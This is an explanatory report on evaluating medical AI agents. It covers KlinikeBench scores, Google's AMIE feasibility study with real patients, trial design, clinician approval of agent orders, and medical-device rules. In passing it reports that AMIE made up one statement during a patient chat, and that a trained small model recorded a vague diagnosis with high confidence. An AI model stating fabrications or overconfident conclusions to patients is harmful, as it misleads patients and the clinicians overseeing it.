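KlinikeBench, released in September 2026, scores how an agent conducts the encounter as well as how it ends. Thirty-five clinicians in Canada and China wrote the cases, and for each one they specified what a competent assessment should include. An agent has 32 turns, and Fang and colleagues mark it on four criteria:

- The diagnosis matches the reference or an accepted alternative.
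- The agent used every required tool, for example by ordering a particular test or making a referral.
- The details of its actions met the clinicians' conditions.
- It asked about every topic on a must-ask list. If the patient volunteers the information, that doesn't count.

An agent passes a case only if it meets all four. The table shows six of the 31 models. The last column is the average share of must-ask topics covered.

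| Model | Passed all four | Correct diagnosis | All required tools used | Must-ask topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.4% | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.8% | 90.7% | 49.8% | 84.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24.3% | 87.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.9% | 80.8% | 53.8% | 76.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.1% | 29.4% | 13.8% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.6% | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% |

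Claude Opus 5 diagnosed about 302 of the 333 cases correctly but passed about 98. GPT-5.3-Codex was nearly as good at naming the disease but used all the required tools in fewer than 1 in 11 cases. These are some of the strongest models anyone has tested this way, so the gap between diagnosis and conduct isn't limited to older models.

The pass rate may exaggerate the gap, because one omission fails the whole case. The median case requires five tools. An agent that used each of them 85% of the time, independently, would use all five in 44% of cases, which is Claude Opus 5's score. Whether an omission would hurt a patient depends on which step was skipped, but the scoring gives a forgotten referral the same weight as a forgotten heart tracing. The clinicians also built each case around a target disease, so KlinikeBench is of little use for estimating how often an agent would raise false alarms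 in healthy people.

Some of the low scores reflect the test conditions. On a set of 50 cases, Grok 4.7 passed 22% under the usual step limit and 50% when the researchers allowed 45 steps, mostly because it used more of the required tools. It passed 38% with 60 steps and 30% with no limit. More steps shouldn't make an agent worse, and the researchers ran each case only once, so chance probably explains much of the later decline. Scores also depended on which model played the patient. Claude Sonnet 5 passed 8% of the 50 cases with one model and 24% with another. The ranking of the models changed less than their scores.

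An agent can also meet all four criteria and still be unfit to talk to a patient. Fang and colleagues compare two passing encounters in a case of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous fast heart rhythm. GPT-6 Astra asked focused questions, explained why the patient should be admitted, and recorded a specific diagnosis with low confidence. Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained on the benchmark, covered the required topics but later wrote incoherent messages. When it ran out of steps, it recorded a vague diagnosis with high confidence.

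That training improved the small model's conduct. After imitating 1,235 successful encounters, it covered an average of 77% of must-ask topics on new cases, up from 40%, and used every required tool in 33% of cases, up from 3%. Its rate of correct diagnoses rose less, from 26% to 39%. Models may therefore skip steps partly because nobody has trained them to take those steps, which would be easier to fix than a lack of medical knowledge.

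### A real clinic: the AMIE study

Simulated patients can't be harmed, so researchers eventually have to observe an agent with real patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt with Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which ran on Gemini 2.5 models. Between April and November 2025, AMIE interviewed patients by text chat before their urgent appointments at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

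AMIE took histories but did not order tests. It asked about the complaint, told the patient which conditions might explain it, and suggested next steps to discuss with the doctor if the patient wanted them. The doctor received the transcript and a summary. AMIE also wrote a full management plan, which the researchers kept for their own analysis and did not show to patients or doctors.

A board-certified physician watched each chat live by screen sharing. The physician could stop the chat if anyone was at risk of harm, if the patient became very distressed or asked to end it, or if the chat could lead to clinical harm. Afterwards the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any mistakes. Of the 114 patients who started, 100 finished the chat, and 98 of those also attended their appointment.

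The physicians stopped none of the 100 chats. They spoke to some patients during the chats, for example to rule out an emergency or to explain when to seek urgent care. The earlier version of the paper counts three such chats, while Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that physicians corrected or added to up to six chats and that AMIE made up one statement.

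No stops in 100 chats is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. These patients were also at lower risk than most, because clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints. Participants needed a computer and tended to be younger than the clinic's other urgent patients. The result applies to AMIE with a physician watching and correcting it, and AMIE alone could have done worse.

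Eight weeks later, three doctors reviewed the patients' charts to determine the final diagnoses. AMIE's first choice was right for 56% of patients, and its list of up to seven conditions included the right one for 90%. Such a list is useful for preparing a doctor for a visit, but an agent that acted on its first choice would have acted on the wrong diagnosis for 43 of the 98 patients.

Even these figures may slightly overstate how well AMIE did. For 52 patients, the final diagnosis was a doctor's judgement that no test had confirmed, and the doctor could have read AMIE's list before making it. The reviewers who settled the diagnoses hadn't seen the list, but they relied on those doctors' charts. AMIE did somewhat better on these patients than on the 46 with a confirming test, though the patients without one may have had simpler illnesses.

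Researchers tracked AMIE's list of diagnoses over each conversation and found that its uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not it ended up with the right answer. A doctor therefore could not have used AMIE's growing certainty to identify its wrong diagnoses.

Other physicians, who did not know who had written each plan, found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the treating doctors'. They rated the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective, which fits the evidence that models recommend too much care. AMIE had only the chat to work from, while the doctors had met their patients. However, 98 patients are too few to show that the two sets of plans are equally safe, because a difference in rare, serious mistakes would probably not appear.

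The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether these patients did better or worse than they would have without AMIE. Google's parent company paid for the study, according to Live Well News.

### What the next studies would have to show

Microsoft and Beth Israel Deaconess plan to test Microsoft's diagnostic system in emergency department waiting rooms. Reuters describes the task as triage, or deciding who needs to be seen first. A triage tool must rank a quiet man with back pain, who may have a torn aorta, ahead of someone with a sprained ankle. Unlike solving a journal case, this doesn't require naming the disease. The tool's most important error is under-triage, the share of urgent patients it ranks too low. Over-triage also matters, because if the tool marks half of the waiting room as urgent, the label won't help staff decide whom to see first. The waiting-room test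 would include true emergencies, which the AMIE study did not.

Google has launched a nationwide study of AI in virtual care. It has also tested a version of AMIE that plans treatment over time, but with actors playing the patients.

A sensible next step for an agent that orders tests is to run it silently. It would receive each patient's information as the case unfolded and record what it would have ordered, while the doctors worked as usual without seeing its output. Researchers could then count the dangerous conditions it would have missed and the procedures it would have added. Running it silently can't harm anyone, but as with old hospital records, the agent never gets the results of tests the doctors didn't order.

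Filling that gap requires a trial in which doctors carry out some of the agent's orders, preferably with patients randomly assigned to care with or without it. The trial has to be large to detect rare harm. Suppose doctors miss a dangerous condition in two of every 1,000 patients, and using the agent would cut that to one. A trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. It would need about as many to detect an increase from one miss per 1,000 patients to two. Excess testing is much more common, so a few hundred patients might be enough to measure it.

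### Who approves the orders

A hospital could limit an agent to giving advice, hold its orders until a clinician approves them, or let it carry out some orders automatically within set limits. Brodeur and colleagues mention two kinds of supervision already used in patient-facing systems. A physician must rate every reply from the company Alan's chatbot within 15 minutes, and in some services a physician reviews the transcript before prescribing anything. An earlier symptom checker, Babylon, had no such review, which raised concern about misdiagnosis.

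When the agent only gives advice, the clinician reads its suggestions and enters any orders, so a bad suggestion reaches the patient only if the clinician agrees with it. This approach takes the most clinical time because the agent adds reading and removes little work. Some doctors in the AMIE study found that the transcript arrived at the wrong moment and made them review the same patient twice. In 16 of the 60 surveys that doctors returned, the doctor reported having had no chance to read the material. Advice can still influence care. In 25 of the other 44 surveys, the doctor reported that AMIE had probably or definitely changed what they did.

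Having a clinician approve each order before it is carried out is quicker. If an agent placed five orders for each of 1,000 patients and the clinician spent a minute on each order, approval would take about 83 hours. The clinician could reject a dangerous drug or a pointless scan, but would review only what the agent ordered. In the clinic example, a careful reviewer could catch many of the 98 false alarms but neither of the two missed patients, because the agent ordered nothing for them. Checking a random tenth of the 884 patients the agent did not flag would find at least one of the two about a fifth of the time. Over several months, such checks would be enough to estimate the miss rate, but they wouldn't protect most of the patients the agent misses.

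Approval also causes delay, and the agent should treat a test that is waiting for approval like any other pending test.

If the hospital let the agent place four of those five orders automatically, approval would take about 17 hours instead of 83. The limits on automatic orders should be in ordinary software that the model cannot override. They might permit a short list of cheap blood tests, cap the number per day, exclude children and pregnant patients, and call a doctor if the patient's blood pressure falls. Such limits reliably stop the problems their designers anticipated, but they don't check whether an order makes sense. An agent could order a needless blood count for every patient and stay within them. MIRA's software, for instance, rejects orders that don't exist but accepts unwise ones. DxDirector leaves physical tasks to a physician, but the model decides when to ask the physician.

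The value of approval depends on how often clinicians notice a wrong order, and there is reason to doubt that they notice most. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, even very experienced radiologists were right only 46% of the time when the AI suggestion was wrong. The physicians who supervised AMIE warned that doctors could rely on it too much or anchor on its list. Seugling (2026), in *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up*, reports on a *JAMA Internal Medicine* paper which argues that a clinician's reasoning errors and a chatbot's add up rather than cancel out. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the mammogram results are consistent with it.

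As a rough illustration, suppose 10% of an agent's orders are wrong. If reviewers caught 80% of those, 2% of all orders would be wrong but still approved. If they caught 46%, a possible rate given the mammogram figure, that share would be 5.4%. It would rise to 6.6% if they also approved 27% of orders unread, matching the share of AMIE surveys in which the doctor had no chance to read the material. Approval would then remove only about a third of the errors, while everyone involved might believe that a doctor had checked every order.

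Hospitals can measure how well reviewers catch wrong orders by running a simulation that mixes known wrong orders with ordinary ones, then recording how many wrong and how many correct orders the reviewers reject. Clinicians could also write down their own leading diagnosis before they see the agent's, just as a radiologist should read a scan before seeing a tool's findings. This takes longer, so hospitals may want to reserve it for orders that could seriously harm the patient.

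### When the agent is a medical device

In both the United States and the European Union, the purpose for which a developer intends the software largely decides whether it is a medical device. Software intended to diagnose disease normally is one. American law has made an exception since 2016, under the 21st Century Cures Act, for some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

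- It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

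An agent that reads laboratory results and written scan reports, then gives a doctor suggestions with reasons, might qualify. One that inspects the X-ray itself would fail the first condition, and one that advises patients directly would fail the third. An agent that places orders automatically would have trouble meeting the last, because no professional reviews its reasons before the order takes effect. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates devices, has published guidance on how it applies these conditions and has revised it more than once.

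The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 has no matching exception for advice that a doctor can check, so an agent that only advises doctors could be exempt in the United States and still need an independent assessment in the EU. The regulation puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa, unless a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or lead to surgery (class IIb), or cause death or irreversible harm (class III). An independent organisation, called a notified body, has to assess products in all three classes before they go on sale. The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in December 2025, so developers need to check which version is in force.
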